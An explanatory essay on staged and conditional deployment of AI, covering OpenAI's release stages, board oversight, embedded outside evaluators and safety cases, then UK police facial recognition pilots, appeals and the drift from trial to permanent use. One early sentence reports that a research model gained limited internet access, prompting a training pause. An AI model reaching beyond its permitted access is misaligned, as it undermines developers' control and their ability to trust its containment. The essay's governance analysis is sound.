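Companies that build the most advanced AI models also release them in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Each stage exposes the model to more people and more kinds of work, so the company can find some faults while few people are using it.

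OpenAI can also act quickly. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. NICE, by comparison, expects to take more than 22 months to revise its advice on stroke filters. A developer can withdraw a model within minutes if it runs on the developer's own computers, but can't recall one that customers have already downloaded.

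OpenAI decides quickly partly because it also develops the model and gathers most of the evidence. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who decide may know the model better than any outsider, but their company earns nothing from a model it does not release.

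OpenAI has since let outside organisations evaluate its models and safeguards on site. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. Publication would let others see whether the company ignored a warning, but this is still a weaker check than a regulator with the power to stop a release.

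There is also no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. OpenAI wants to build safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation.

Staff use can't fill this gap for rare failures. If a model completes 3,000 tasks for staff without a serious incident, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But a rate of one in 2,000 would still produce 500 serious incidents a day if the public used the model for a million tasks a day. Staff also don't try to misuse the model as criminals would. For the worst harms that developers worry about, such as help with a biological attack, nobody would want to measure the risk by waiting for incidents.

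### The case for borrowing the model

If a tool works, people benefit as soon as someone uses it. The Croydon arrests included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and some of them might still be free if police had waited for a new law and a completed trial. But a patient who accepts an uncertain operation hopes to gain from it personally, whereas almost everyone who passes a police camera gives up some privacy for other people's benefit. Governments do impose small burdens on many people for the general good, such as airport searches, but normally under specific legislation. Big Brother Watch objects in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition has spread without it.

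Real use can also supply evidence that laboratory tests cannot. A test on stored photographs measures how often an algorithm matches faces correctly, but not whether officers question an alert before acting on it. Yeung and Li are critical of the police trials but accept that real-world testing is an important opportunity to collect evidence. Those trials suggest that police will waste the opportunity unless somebody decides beforehand what to measure and what to compare it with.

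Conditional use also gives governments an option between a ban and unrestricted use. Gikay, in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, opposes a complete ban and argues for gradual changes to the law, including national rules on watchlists. A ban would prevent police from finding out whether the benefits of a carefully limited system outweighed its drawbacks. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, start from a more restrictive position and argue that expansion should not be treated as inevitable. The two positions are fairly close, because a force could follow Gikay's gradual approach and still need good evidence before each step, provided that the results could lead it to use fewer cameras as well as more.

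### The case against

The most serious objection is that people outside medicine often can't refuse the use of an AI tool. A patient can decline a filter meant to prevent stroke and still have the heart valve. But someone who avoids a street because of the cameras has to take another route, and someone who refuses a benefits agency's assessment may get no money.

Supporters can point out that consent is not the only source of legitimate authority, and that hospitals also struggle to seek it when software reads every scan. A legislature can authorise a use, and people can have a right to an explanation, a human decision and an appeal. These are reasonable substitutes for consent when someone loses a benefit that can be restored. They are much weaker when police have already arrested someone, because a later apology does not undo the arrest.

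Appeals are also a poor measure of how often a tool is wrong. Suppose that an AI tool leads an agency to refuse 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If only 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal and win, the agency will record 50 mistakes, an error rate of 0.5% instead of 10%. The people least able to appeal may also be those whose claims the tool most often gets wrong. An agency would get a better estimate by having trained staff reassess a random sample of refused claims without seeing the tool's answer.

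That works for claims because the rules usually determine who is entitled to what. Many other harms are open to dispute. Doctors can agree on what counts as a stroke, but people disagree on whether scanning an innocent person's face is a harm at all, and on how many arrests would justify doing it to 470,000 people, and more data will not settle those disagreements. An assessor can still measure wrongful stops, missed suspects and differences between racial groups, and leave elected representatives to weigh privacy against arrests. However, the measured results may dominate the decision simply because they come with numbers.

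Temporary permission also tends to become permanent. Three months after the Croydon pilot ended, the Metropolitan Police planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The government has also spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, complained in January that the government was announcing a major expansion while its consultation was still open. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked the government to hold back 40 new vans until it had considered the responses. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), MPs did not begin to examine whether new police technologies deliver the intended benefits until 25 November.

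Police can reply that a successful pilot ought to lead to wider use, and that a rule against expansion would make pilots pointless. This argument is fair if the pilot could have failed. But nobody appears to have said beforehand what result in Croydon would have led the force to remove the cameras, and without a comparison area, almost any fall in crime could count as success.

A fixed end date could make stopping the default, with use continuing only if someone outside the organisation agrees to renew it. The American deadline of April 2026 gives some idea of what to expect. Veterans Affairs withdrew four tools, the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled one, and Homeland Security missed the deadline but kept using an app that lets its agents identify people by their faces.
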